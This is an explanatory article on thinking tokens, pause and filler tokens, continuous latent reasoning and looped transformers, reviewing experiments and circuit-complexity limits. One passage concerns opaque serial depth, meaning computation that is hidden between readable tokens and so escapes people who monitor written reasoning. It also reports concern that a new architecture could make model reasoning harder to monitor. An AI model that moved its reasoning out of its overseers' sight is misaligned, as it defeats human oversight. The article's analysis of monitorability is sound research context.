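# Thinking tokens: extra positions and repeated steps that give transformers more computation before they answer

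## How a transformer computes an answer, and what an extra position changes

Thinking tokens are extra positions in a language model's input that give the model more computation before it answers, without giving it new information. They can be a row of dots between the question and the answer, or a special symbol that means nothing outside the model. A transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, however easy or hard the next word is to predict, so extra positions give it more computation. Two related methods also add computation. One feeds the model's internal state back in where the next word would go, and the other runs the model's layers several times at the same place in the text. Experimental results differ on how much any of these methods helps, and on whether the extra computation is the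 reason when one does.

### From text to the next word

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it looks up an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers learned in training, and it also receives the token's position in the sequence. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per position and outputs one vector per position, called a hidden state.

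Two operations follow one another inside a layer. Attention lets a position gather information from other positions: it compares a query vector, made from its own state, with a key vector from each of the others, and takes a weighted sum of their value vectors in which the best matches weigh most. A feedforward network then transforms the result, separately at each position. In slightly simplified notation, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, describe the layer at position k like this:

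aₖ = LN( Attn(vₖ; v₁, …, vₖ) + vₖ )

v′ₖ = LN( FF(aₖ) + aₖ )

Here v₁ to vₖ are the vectors that enter the layer, v′ₖ is the hidden state that leaves it, FF is the feedforward network and LN is a rescaling step. The inputs stop at k because the causal mask lets a position use only itself and earlier positions. Adding text at the end therefore doesn't change the earlier hidden states, so the software can keep their keys and values in a key-value cache and run the computation only for the new position.

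To write an answer, the model converts the top layer's hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks one. It appends that token to the sequence, looks up its embedding and starts again from the bottom layer. In a standard transformer, information gets from late layers back to early ones only through the tokens that the model writes. The cache can't carry it back, because each layer reads only the keys and values stored for that same layer, which were computed from the states one layer below. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) base their analysis on this fact in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

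### Parallel width and serial depth

With K positions and L layers, the model performs K × L layer evaluations before it produces the first word of its answer. A 32-layer model performs 320 evaluations for a ten-token addition problem, but more than 32,000 for a thousand-token letter followed by the question of whether it is in English. Goyal and colleagues call this limit arbitrary, since the length of a question doesn't determine how much work its answer needs.

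The total number of evaluations combines parallel width and serial depth. Parallel width, K, is the number of positions at which each layer computes before the answer. The evaluations within a layer don't depend on each other, so a graphics chip can do them all at once. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of evaluations in which each needs the result of the one before, and here it is L. Information can move any distance between positions, even from the first token of the prompt to the last, but each move takes place inside a layer, so there can be at most L moves in sequence.

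Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, describe a task where this hurts accuracy. The model must predict what a short program prints after it sets a few variables and raises or lowers them, with some changes made only if a variable currently has a certain value. The model cannot process a conditional statement until it has computed the variable's current value, which may depend on an earlier conditional, and each updated value is stored one layer higher than the last. Letting the bottom layer read high-layer states from earlier positions raised accuracy on a three-variable version from 33.7% to 99.1%.

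Some tasks that look sequential need little depth. A person adds a hundred numbers one after another, but a machine can add pairs of them at the same time, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and finish in seven rounds. A shallow, wide computation is enough for any problem that can be rearranged this way. A later section discusses how large this class of problems is, which is a question in circuit complexity theory.

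### Ten dots and ten fed-back states

If a model has 32 layers and ten dots are placed between the question and the answer, each dot passes through all 32 layers, which adds 10 × 32 = 320 layer evaluations. Ten of these are wasted, because the top layer's output at a position is used only to predict the next token, and only the prediction at the last position matters. The dots add no new weights to the model except, at most, one new embedding.

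The dots share an embedding, but they do not all compute the same thing, because the network also has access to their positions in the sequence. One dot's hidden state can hold a comparison between two numbers in the question while its neighbour's holds a comparison between two others. The answer position then collects the results. Adding dots does not increase serial depth, which stays at 32 layers however many dots there are. A fact from the question can reach a dot in layer 1 and the answer position in layer 2, but that route uses two of the 32 layers.

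Every hidden state is the same whether the model generates the ten dots itself or the user types them into the prompt. Generating them takes ten passes, one after another, but each pass only feeds the embedding of a dot back into the bottom layer, and that embedding was known in advance. The number of dots can carry a little information forward, but only if the model decides when to stop.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) replaces the dots with hidden states. The model takes the final hidden state at the last position and uses it as the next input, in place of a word's embedding, so the bottom layer starts from what the top layer has just computed. The pass over the question produces the first such state, and feeding back ten states takes ten more passes, each of which must wait for the one before. The serial depth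 can therefore reach 11 × 32 = 352. The additional work is the same 320 layer evaluations that the dots require, but done in sequence instead of in parallel. This takes longer, because no amount of hardware can run the eleven passes at the same time. The depth of 352 is also a maximum, and training may not produce a model that uses it.

Chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out as text before its answer, also reaches 352 with ten written tokens. Each token is chosen from the top layer's output and goes back in at the bottom, so later steps can build on it. People can read a written token, but it carries far less information than a fed-back hidden state. One of the example networks that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. Choosing one token conveys at most about 17 bits, while feeding back the hidden state would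 pass on all 2,048 numbers.

Counting in layers is a little crude, because a layer is itself a bundle of smaller steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count instead the longest path through a circuit of elementary operations, and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

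where d is the length of a hidden state, S is the number of positions, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs. With 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a 1,000-token prompt, the depth is 32 × 75 = 2,400. Ten dots leave it at exactly 2,400. Even doubling the whole sequence adds only 32, a little over 1%, whereas eleven chained passes bring it to about 26,400. So the claim that extra positions add no depth is very nearly true in the finer count as well.

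Both of these papers focus on a narrower quantity, opaque serial depth, which resets to zero at every token that a person could read. By that measure, a model that reasons in ordinary text for an hour is no deeper than one pass, while a chain of fed-back states counts in full. The measure exists because people who monitor AI systems read the written reasoning and can't see the computation between two written words. It became a matter of public argument in September 2026, when a news report described an architecture behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of its frontier models, Astra included, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown only slowly in recent years among models with published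 designs. Developers have added serial steps through longer written reasoning instead.

### Four kinds of extra computation

Two questions sort the methods: what enters the network at the extra step, and whether training prepared the model for it.

| Method | What enters at the extra step | Trained for it? | Parallel width | Possible serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | A learned embedding with no meaning in ordinary text | Yes | K + M | L |
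| Filler tokens | Ordinary text with no bearing on the question | Usually not | K + M | L |
| Continuous thoughts | The hidden state from the previous step | Yes | K + M | (M + 1) × L |
| Looped layers | The output of the same layers at the same position | Usually | K | r × L, for r runs of the whole stack |

K is the number of positions in the question, L the number of layers and M the number of added positions.

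Pause tokens and filler tokens are the same architecturally, but they differ in what the model has learned to do with them. A pause token has its own embedding, and the model has been trained with it at positions where it had to delay its answer. Filler can be dots, counting, or lorem ipsum, and there is no evident reason to expect a model that has only seen dots as punctuation to compute anything useful at those positions. Some tokens fall between the two categories. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) trained small models to use plain dots, which look like filler but are close to pause tokens because of that training.

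A looped transformer adds no positions, so strictly it has no thinking tokens, but it also does more computation before the next word, by adding depth. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of replacing a 120-layer model with 60 layers that run twice. The two models have the same serial depth, but the looped one has half as many distinct layers to store. They also note that if layers at different depths share one key-value cache, an early run of the loop can read what a late run stored at a previous position, so depth grows with the length of the text.

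### Other things called thinking tokens

Companies that sell access to reasoning models often charge for "thinking tokens", which are written chain of thought that the customer may or may not see. These tokens have content, and the model takes each one back in as input, so they add serial depth, which dots do not.

A second usage covers words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however" in the middle of written reasoning. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, counted an average of 106 of them per response in a small reasoning model, and twice as many in wrong responses as in right ones. The difference could arise because hard problems draw longer responses. Their intervention is better evidence. When they made eight such expressions less likely, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems hardly changed and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. They also inserted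 a single "wait" into responses that had none, and the probability of another one rose a hundredfold over the next twenty positions. The word evidently changes what the model writes next, and it does so through its meaning, so it tells us little about blank positions.

Memory tokens look much more like thinking tokens. In *Memory Transformer*, Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020) placed up to 20 learned vectors in front of the input, and the layers processed these like any other position. They wanted somewhere to store facts about a whole sentence that fit badly into the state of any one word. Translation quality on the standard BLEU scale rose from 24.65 to 25.58, and fell to 3.87 when they removed the 20 tokens from the trained model, which had clearly come to depend on them. The important difference from a pause token is placement. The part of their network that read the source sentence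 had no causal mask, so a memory token at the front could still attend to every word. In a model with a causal mask, a token placed before the question cannot attend to it, so its hidden states are the same whatever the question is.

Image models can also use extra positions, which were introduced to fix a fault. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported that in large models about 2% of the patches, mostly plain background, ended up with hidden states about ten times larger than the rest. These patches had lost much of the information about their own part of the picture and gained information about the whole. A simple classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 17.1% of the time from a single ordinary patch and 79.1% of the time from one of the odd patches.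 Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was using uninformative patches as working space. They gave it learned tokens with no image content, called registers, to use instead, and discarded them at the output. The odd patches disappeared, and scores held steady or rose slightly.

This is suggestive for language models, because the network took over spare positions for internal work without being trained to. But registers seem mostly to clean up the attention maps, and one register was enough for that. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) imitates their effect in already trained models, without retraining, by editing the few neurons that create the oversized states. Registers have nonetheless become routine, and every model in *ViT-5* (2026) has four. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) treats memory tokens and registers as the same mechanism with separate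 histories. It puts such tokens inside a looped transformer, where they persist from one run of the layers to the next as working memory.

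## Thinking and pause tokens learned in training

### One extra token per word in a recurrent network

An early test of thinking tokens used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, rather than a transformer. In *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling* (2024), Herel and Mikolov trained a language model with a single LSTM layer of 450 units and added one special token after every word of the text, an idea they had presented in a 2023 conference abstract. An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a hidden state with each one. An extra token passes that state through the layer again, so it adds serial depth, which a row of dots in a transformer does not.

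They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. They left the added tokens out of the score.

| Text | No added tokens | One per word | Two per word | Three per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| WikiText-2 | 76.8 | 82.4 | 89.1 | 94.0 |
| Economics textbook | 49.0 | 51.4 | 56.2 | 60.9 |
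| Mathematics questions | 19.8 | 19.8 | 21.0 | 24.4 |

One thinking token per word made predictions worse on three of the four collections and made no difference on the mathematics questions, where calculation should matter most. Two or three tokens per word made predictions worse on all four. Herel and Mikolov suggest that the network forgets earlier words while it processes the extra tokens. A transformer should be less prone to this, since attention can reach any earlier position.

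The paper supports the method with sentences where the thinking tokens helped, chosen from those on which the two networks differed most. On "What is the remainder when 8922293 is divided by 263? 18", perplexity fell from 16.8 to 13.1. But two separately trained networks always differ on individual sentences, and because both averaged 19.8 on the mathematics questions, gains on some questions must have come with losses on others.

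They also published the probability of each word, which shows that in this example the network became better at predicting how the question would continue, but no better at division. The probability of "remainder" rose from 5.9% to 39.1%, accounting for more than half of the improvement. Most of the rest came from the number 8922293, which no calculation could predict. The probability of the correct answer, 18, fell slightly, from 2.02% to 1.92%.

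### Pauses in pretraining and finetuning

Goyal and colleagues asked whether a transformer could learn to use such positions if its training included them from the start. Their pause token had one learned embedding, which made up about a millionth of the larger model's parameters. They tried the token in both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict general text (here 200 billion tokens from web pages), and finetuning, which adapts the model to one task.

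In pretraining they inserted pauses at random places, amounting to 10% of each 2,048-token sequence, and trimmed the sequence back to its old length. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, was

loss = Σ −log p(xₖ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₖ), over every k for which xₖ₊₁ is not a pause

If two pauses fall between "sat" and "on", the model's outputs at "sat" and at the first pause don't count toward the training loss, because the next token in each case is a pause. The model has to predict "on" only at the second pause. It therefore doesn't learn to write pauses, only to keep computing when it receives them. In finetuning, Goyal and colleagues placed 10 or 50 pauses after the question, ignored all outputs before the last pause, and trained on the answer as usual. At test time, they added pauses and ignored outputs in the same way.

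They compared four combinations of ordinary and pause training. These are the results for the model with 1 billion parameters, as percentages. Where there are two numbers, the first is with 10 pauses and the second with 50.

| Task | No pauses | Finetuning only | Pretraining only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 36.4 | 36.6 / 40.2 | 38.4 | 51.7 / 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 / 28.7 | 27.7 | 34.8 / 32.3 |
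| GSM8K | 7.5 | 6.9 / 6.5 | 7.7 | 8.5 / 7.7 |
| LAMBADA | 16.4 | 18.4 / 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 / 18.5 |
| WebQuestions | 13.7 | 9.0 / 12.4 | 15.0 | 13.8 / 16.0 |
| Natural Questions | 23.6 | 24.3 / 23.9 | 24.3 | 24.9 / 26.9 |
| CoQA | 29.9 | 30.7 / 30.3 | 31.1 | 31.3 / 31.6 |
| PhysicalIQA | 73.3 | 73.9 / 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 / 74.2 |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 37.9 / 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.7 / 37.8 |

With pauses in both stages, the model improved on eight of the nine tasks. The largest gain was on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage. Goyal and colleagues report this gain as 18 points, though their detailed results show 19.5 with 50 pauses and 15.3 with 10. The score on CommonsenseQA rose by 8 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. That is about 13 more problems out of 1,319, hardly more than the variation between repeat runs.

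Adding pauses only during finetuning gave small gains on some tasks and losses on GSM8K and WebQuestions. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that ordinary pretraining gives a model strong biases, such as one towards quick computations, that keep it from making full use of the pauses. If so, the method is expensive to adopt, because almost every available model was pretrained the ordinary way.

The model with pauses only in pretraining helps show whether the gains come from pauses at test time or from pause-pretraining producing a better model with or without them. On SQuAD and CommonsenseQA, a better model can't be the explanation, since the pause-pretrained model gained little until it also had pauses in finetuning and at test time. It may well be the explanation on CoQA and PhysicalIQA, where the model came within half a point of its best score without any pauses at test time.

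### How firm the result is

Each number in the table is an average of five runs that differ only in their finetuning, so each kind of pretraining seems to have produced just one model of each size. Two models that differ only in the random seed of their pretraining can score differently after finetuning, and the experiment doesn't measure by how much. The pause-pretrained model did about as well as the standard one on SQuAD when neither had pauses after pretraining, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply better overall by chance.

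The smaller model, with 130 million parameters, only partly repeated these results. It improved on six tasks, one of them minimally, and again gained up to 8 points on CommonsenseQA, but it showed no gain on SQuAD. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the capacity for enough different computations to fill the extra positions. They also offer a theorem, covered in the next section, on tasks that need more parallel operations than the question has tokens. But the SQuAD gain could also have disappeared because the larger model's gain was partly due to chance in a single pretraining run.

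The best number of pauses varied by task. Results on GSM8K were better with 10 pauses and fell back near the baseline with 50, while results on SQuAD were better with 50. For their main comparison, Goyal and colleagues used the better of the two results on each task, which gave the pause models two attempts and the standard model one. Other choices put the pause models at a disadvantage, because they reused the learning rate and batch size tuned for the standard model and their pretraining contained 10% less real text. However, the pause models had extra computation in finetuning and at test time. A later section examines the claim that a deeper network would have made worse use of that computation.

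The position of the pauses also mattered. Moving them in front of the question lowered the SQuAD score from 55.9% to 44.0%, even though they could still attend to the question, because the model could attend to the whole prompt in both directions during finetuning.

A model finetuned with 10 pauses kept most of its accuracy with 5 to 25 pauses at test time. With no pauses at test time, the model trained with them in both stages lost accuracy drastically. That drop might have occurred even if the pauses computed nothing, because finetuning had only trained the model to begin its answer after a pause, never directly after the question.

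### One embedding with too many jobs

Vennam, Valente and colleagues (2024), including Herel, reported worse results in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*. They took a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had pretrained in the ordinary way and finetuned it on GSM8K. It solved 6.30% of the problems without thinking tokens, 4.51% with them and 18.7% with chain of thought. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it scored 37.2% with or without thinking tokens and 42.0% with chain of thought. These results fit those of Goyal and colleagues, whose model also got worse at GSM8K when it had pauses only in finetuning.

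In a second experiment, they trained a small transformer from scratch to multiply. On two-digit numbers, it got 0.0% right when it answered at once, 7.32% with thinking tokens and 91.9% with chain of thought. Thinking tokens did beat answering at once here, but that baseline may have trained badly, since a score of zero is strange for a task with only about 8,100 different questions. On three-digit numbers, the model got 0.01% right with thinking tokens and 66.3% with chain of thought.

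Chain of thought did far better than thinking tokens, but extra computation explains only part of the gap. The chain-of-thought training data included the intermediate steps of every multiplication. With thinking tokens, the model had to discover a method from the final answers alone, without the serial depth that written steps provide.

Vennam and colleagues attribute the poor results to the use of one embedding for every occurrence of the thinking token. Each time the token appears in training, the gradient moves its embedding in whatever direction would have helped at that point. If the token serves a different purpose in every context, these updates largely cancel. They tracked the embedding through training and found that it hardly moved from its initial value, and that its gradients added up to less than those of any other token. When they used two thinking tokens with separate embeddings,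 both embeddings moved and had large summed gradients.

These measurements show that the embedding learned little. They don't establish that this caused the low accuracy, because Vennam and colleagues don't report accuracy for the version with two embeddings. A thinking token can also be useful even if its embedding never changes, since training can adjust every layer of the network to combine a fixed embedding with the position and the question. The argument would also count against chain of thought, which works even though the digit 7, for example, has the same embedding in all the different steps of a written multiplication. Goyal and colleagues also found gains with a single shared embedding.

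### Separate embeddings, tested for accuracy

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba ran a better test of separate embeddings in *Enhancing Latent Computation in Transformers with Latent Tokens*. They froze all the weights of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and trained only the embeddings of the added tokens, which they inserted at regular intervals throughout the question and the answer. Each added token shared the position number of the word that followed it, so the real text kept the numbering it had in pretraining.

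In one comparison, they inserted four tokens after every eight, using either the same four embeddings everywhere or separate sets for different parts of the text, so both versions had the same number of extra positions. On the 1B model, separate sets raised GSM8K accuracy from 11.1% to 14.0% and also improved scores on the other two tasks, sentence splitting and reading comprehension. On the 8B model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 53.7% to 55.3%, but the reading comprehension score fell slightly.

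Separate sets also meant four times as many trainable parameters, which matters a great deal when the rest of the model is frozen. Sun and colleagues controlled for this by comparing two versions with four embeddings each. One inserted all four every eight tokens, and the other inserted only one, chosen according to the part of the text. Although the second version added only a quarter as much computation, its GSM8K accuracy was close to the first's, at 12.5% against 11.1% with the 1B model and 52.6% against 53.7% with the 8B model.

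They also tried placing all the tokens before the question. Llama models have a causal mask, so tokens there can't attend to the question and can only act as a learned instruction, which is called prompt tuning. The three placements below have the same number of trainable parameters, and the scores are for GSM8K.

| Placement of the added tokens | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (worked examples in the prompt) | 6.9% | 49.2% |
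| 16 in front of the question | 13.5% | 54.4% |
| 16 after the question | 12.6% | 50.0% |
| Four after every eight tokens, separate sets | 14.0% | 55.3% |

Tokens placed before the question produced nearly the whole gain, although the model could not process the question at those positions. Tokens placed after the question, where Goyal and colleagues put their pauses, did worse, and on the 8B model they barely did better than worked examples. Regular insertion beat prompt tuning by no more than the variation between runs.

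It was much larger on some artificial tasks. In one, the model gets a list such as Var0=29, Var1=24 and has to add two of the variables. Sun and colleagues trained on lists of up to 14 variables and then tested on lists of 50 or more. Two added tokens before each comma gave 72.4% correct answers, compared with 27.9% for 20 tokens in front and 22.9% for 20 at the end. They chose 20 to match the average number of added tokens in training, and conclude that more computation isn't the only reason for the gain. But a test list of 50 variables has about 50 commas, so the better method had around 100 added tokens instead of 20. The task does show that an added token beside each item can help a model find the item later.

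### Pauses between reasoning steps

In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared different placements of the same number of pauses. They finetuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on written solutions to mathematics problems and, separately, on code. One of the placements they tested is DIT, a 2025 method by Eunki Kim, Sangryul Kim and James Thorne that puts pauses before words the model predicts with low confidence. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and four code benchmarks.

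| Placement of the pauses | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| After the question | 50.5 | 66.6 |
| Random places in the answer | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| Before hard-to-predict words (DIT) | 46.4 | 66.9 |
| Between reasoning steps or lines of code | 53.9 | 67.7 |
| Between steps, with the model also trained to predict the pauses | 51.3 | 64.9 |

Pauses between steps did better in both columns, but the evidence from mathematics is weak. One of the five benchmarks, AMC23, has only 40 problems, and four more correct answers there account for 2.0 of the 2.5 points gained. On GSM8K the gain was 0.6 points. However, the average improved on all six models that Kim and colleagues finetuned on mathematics, which ranged from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The evidence that DIT does harm is stronger, since GSM8K accuracy fell from 82.4% to 68.0%. Low confidence may be a poor guide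 to where a pause would help, because a model can have low confidence in a word when several words would do equally well, and more computation won't change that.

Kim and colleagues think the gains come mainly from how pauses change what finetuning does to the rest of the network, rather than from extra computation. Normally the model has to use the hidden state at the full stop ending a reasoning step to predict the first word of the next step. A pause in between removes this need, so the hidden state can hold other information. To check this, they trained simple classifiers to read the result of each step from the hidden state at the full stop. The classifiers were right 28.2% of the time after finetuning with pauses and 13.3% after finetuning without, although the two models were about equally good at the task.

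They also argue that pauses protect what a model learned earlier. A two-layer transformer learned one set of number sequences and then a second, which had either a pause after every number or no pauses. Its loss on the first set ended near 1.5 with pauses and near 6 without. A longer version, with four sets in turn, gave a smaller difference at the same stage, 2.7 with pauses and 5.8 without. A simpler explanation is that the network could tell from the format which rule applied, because only the second set contained pauses and the test on the first set had none. Without pauses, the two sets looked alike, so learning the new rule meant overwriting the old one.

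Their reinforcement learning experiment is more relevant to the question of computation. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers, and the training process adjusts its weights to favour the correct ones. Kim and colleagues had the model write its answers without pauses, and inserted pauses only when they calculated the update. Compared with standard training, average accuracy on four benchmarks was still 1.3 points higher for a 1.7B model and 0.4 points higher for a 4B model. Differences this small could be noise. If they are real, they must come from training, because the model had no extra positions while writing.

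### Models that ask for more steps, and the 2023 method at larger scale

In all of these experiments, a fixed rule determined how long the model waited before each word. Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Breath*, let the model decide when to answer. This team at Google DeepMind inserted up to three pauses after every token of text, which gives the model up to four chances to predict the next one. At each step it can answer or output a special "don't know" token. If dᵢ is the probability of "don't know" at step i, and tᵢ is the probability that an answer at that step would be correct, then training minimises

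loss = −log Σᵢ sᵢ tᵢ, where sᵢ = d₁ ⋯ dᵢ₋₁ (1 − dᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the probability that the model answers at step i, and the last d is fixed at zero so that the model must answer by the last step. In a two-step case where t₁ is 0.2 and t₂ is 0.6, a model that always answers at the first step is right with probability 0.2, and one that always waits is right with probability 0.6, so training pushes d₁ up. If the two values were reversed, training would push d₁ down. Goyal and colleagues' loss scores only the last step, even when an earlier output was better.

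The trained model waited very little after fragments such as "didn" and "isn", whose continuation is obvious, and longer after plural nouns such as "players". The probability of "don't know" correlated only weakly with the actual improvement at the next step, with coefficients between 0.16 and 0.38. The method saved no computation in these experiments because all the pauses were in the sequence whether or not the model used them. In effect, the model was choosing which of its outputs to use.

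Galashov and colleagues also retested the 2023 loss on larger models, the 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma. The table shows perplexities on web text, and the last two columns use three pauses per token.

| Model | No pauses | No pauses, four times the text | Pauses, 2023 loss | Pauses, "don't know" loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, finetuned | 12.17 | 11.95 | 11.98 | 11.66 |
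| 4B, finetuned | 10.67 | 10.69 | 10.36 | 10.13 |
| 2B, trained from scratch | 12.89 | not given | 12.50 | 12.05 |

Ordinary pauses lowered perplexity by 1.6% to 3%, and "don't know" lowered it further. The finetuned 4B model also did better with pauses on GSM8K, where it wrote out its reasoning and the pauses went between the tokens. It scored 47.6% without pauses, 53.2% with the 2023 loss and 53.9% with "don't know". On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 49.2%, 52.7% and 54.0%. The HellaSwag scores are of little use, because two of the three versions scored just under the 25% expected from guessing.

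This is a loose replication at two to four times the original scale, but not an independent one, since Vaishnavh Nagarajan was an author of both papers. It also contradicts part of the earlier finding, because pauses here helped models that had been through ordinary pretraining. Galashov and colleagues point to three changes that might explain the difference. They put pauses after every token rather than at scattered places, gave the first, second and third pause separate embeddings, and let consecutive pauses share one position number. They did not test these changes one at a time. The model trained from scratch is closest to the 2023 recipe, but they report only perplexity for it, so the paper does not retest the earlier large gains on SQuAD and CommonsenseQA.

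Three pauses per token also mean four times as many positions to compute. The column with four times the text matches this training compute by filling the same sequence length with real text. On the 2B model, the extra text did slightly better than pauses trained with the 2023 loss. On the 4B model it did clearly worse, but there the extra text brought no improvement, which is surprising and may mean that the learning rate, which the team had chosen on the 2B model, was a poor fit. Pauses trained with the "don't know" loss beat the extra text on both models. These comparisons don't match inference compute, because the pause models still process four positions for each token of text and the baseline processes one.

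## What content-free positions can compute, and whether training finds it

Pause tokens may fail to help because the task doesn't need anything that extra positions can compute, or because the model didn't learn the right computation in training. Theorists have worked out fairly exactly what extra positions can compute, but they know much less about whether models learn to compute it. The clearest evidence on learning comes from small models trained on artificial tasks.

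### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that turns a string of bits into an answer. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Complexity theorists classify problems by how large and how deep a circuit must become as the input length, n, increases. Two classes matter here:

- **AC0** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. Constant depth means the same depth for every input length, and polynomial size means at most about nᶜ gates for some fixed c. AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs.
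- **TC0** has the same limits on depth and size, but also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1.

Threshold gates let a circuit count. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones. No AC0 circuit can compute parity for every length, but two layers of threshold gates can. In the first layer, gate k outputs 1 if the string has at least k ones. The second layer adds these outputs with alternating signs, which gives 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, the string 10110 has three ones, so the first three gates output 1, the other two output 0, and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1.

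Adding a list of numbers in pairs takes more rounds as the list grows, but threshold circuits of constant depth can add any quantity of short numbers.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays inside TC0, as William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 for models whose numbers have about log n bits. Within a layer, the network multiplies, divides and exponentiates short numbers and sums as many as n of them. A threshold circuit can do each of these steps at constant depth, so a fixed number of layers also needs only constant depth. Pfau and colleagues point out that adding filler dots doesn't change this. If simulating the model on n positions takes n³ gates, then simulating it on n² positions takes n⁶, which is still polynomial, and the circuit is no deeper.

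Theorists believe, based on an unproved conjecture, that many problems lie outside TC0, such as carrying out a long list of rearrangements, checking whether two points in a network are connected, and evaluating a nested logical formula. If the conjecture holds, a fixed transformer can't solve these problems at every input length, even with dots.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, express the limit as a maximum accuracy. In one of their tasks, the input is a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60 called A5, and the answer is the single rearrangement that results from doing them all in order. Under the same kind of conjecture, constant-depth circuits do no better on long lists than guessing, which is right one time in 60. He, Fan and colleagues prove that a model falls to this level, whatever its training, if its written reasoning is replaced by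 filler or by anything else that doesn't depend on what the reasoning contained.

He and colleagues also trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result solved every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the written results were erased. That drop is weak evidence, since these models had learned to answer only after a written chain. Models trained to answer directly are more informative. They did well on short lists and failed on longer ones, and the length at which they failed grew with the number of layers. The limit therefore depends on how long the list is relative to the number of layers, and a model with a hundred layers might handle quite long lists before it fails.

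### One position for every combination of items

Extra positions can still help a lot within TC0. One attention layer can compare each of n positions with every other, which covers about n² pairs, but some problems require checking triples or larger groups. With nᵏ added positions, the network can assign one position to every combination of k items and check them all at once. It can work out which combination to assign to a position from that position's number. For example, with ten items and a hundred dots numbered 00 to 99, it can use dot 37 to check items 3 and 7.

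Pfau and colleagues tested this on a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of items, each a short string of digits, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zero. The addition is separate for each digit and modulo 10, so only the last digit of each sum counts. Take four items:

A = 05, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13

There are six pairs, so six dots are enough. For A and B, the first digits give 0 + 7 = 7 and the second digits give 5 + 5 = 10, which counts as 0, so the sum is 70. A third item would have to be 30 to cancel it, and the list contains no 30.

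| Dot | Layer 1: sum of the pair | Item that would cancel it | Layer 2: is it in the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | 30 | No |
| A and C | 27 | 83 | No |
| A and D | 18 | 92 | No |
| B and C | 97 | 13 | Yes, D |
| B and D | 88 | 22 | Yes, C |
| C and D | 35 | 75 | Yes, B |

B, C and D cancel because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. Three dots find this triple, each starting from a different pair of its items. In layer 1, attention at each dot fetches two items and the feedforward network adds them. In layer 2, each dot attends to the whole list again to find the missing item. In layer 3, the answer position attends to all six dots and outputs True if any of them found a match.

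The layers do different work, but the model processes all six dots in parallel because none depends on another's result. A longer list needs more dots but no more layers. Twelve items make 66 pairs and 220 triples, but one dot per pair is enough because attention in layer 2 handles the third item.

The number of positions needed grows quickly with the size of the combinations. For a hundred items, one position per pair comes to about 10,000, and one per triple comes to a million. Polynomial growth is modest in complexity theory, but these counts far exceed the 10 or 50 pauses used in the experiments with language models.

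### What the theorems assume

Goyal and colleagues proved an early version of this advantage for a two-layer transformer. In their task, the network must carry out N separate operations, each on two of the n input tokens, and then combine the results. A model that has to compare five possible answers with six pieces of evidence, for example, needs N = 30 comparisons. They make three assumptions about the network:

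- A hidden state holds the value of one token, along with its position.
- Each position in a layer can carry out one operation, or the final combining step.
- The attention layer has enough parameters to choose any two inputs for each of C positions, where C is much larger than n.

Under these assumptions, the transformer can do the task without pauses only if N is at most n. With N − n pauses, it can do the task for any N up to C. The idea is that a large model has learned many more operations than it can run at the positions in a short question.

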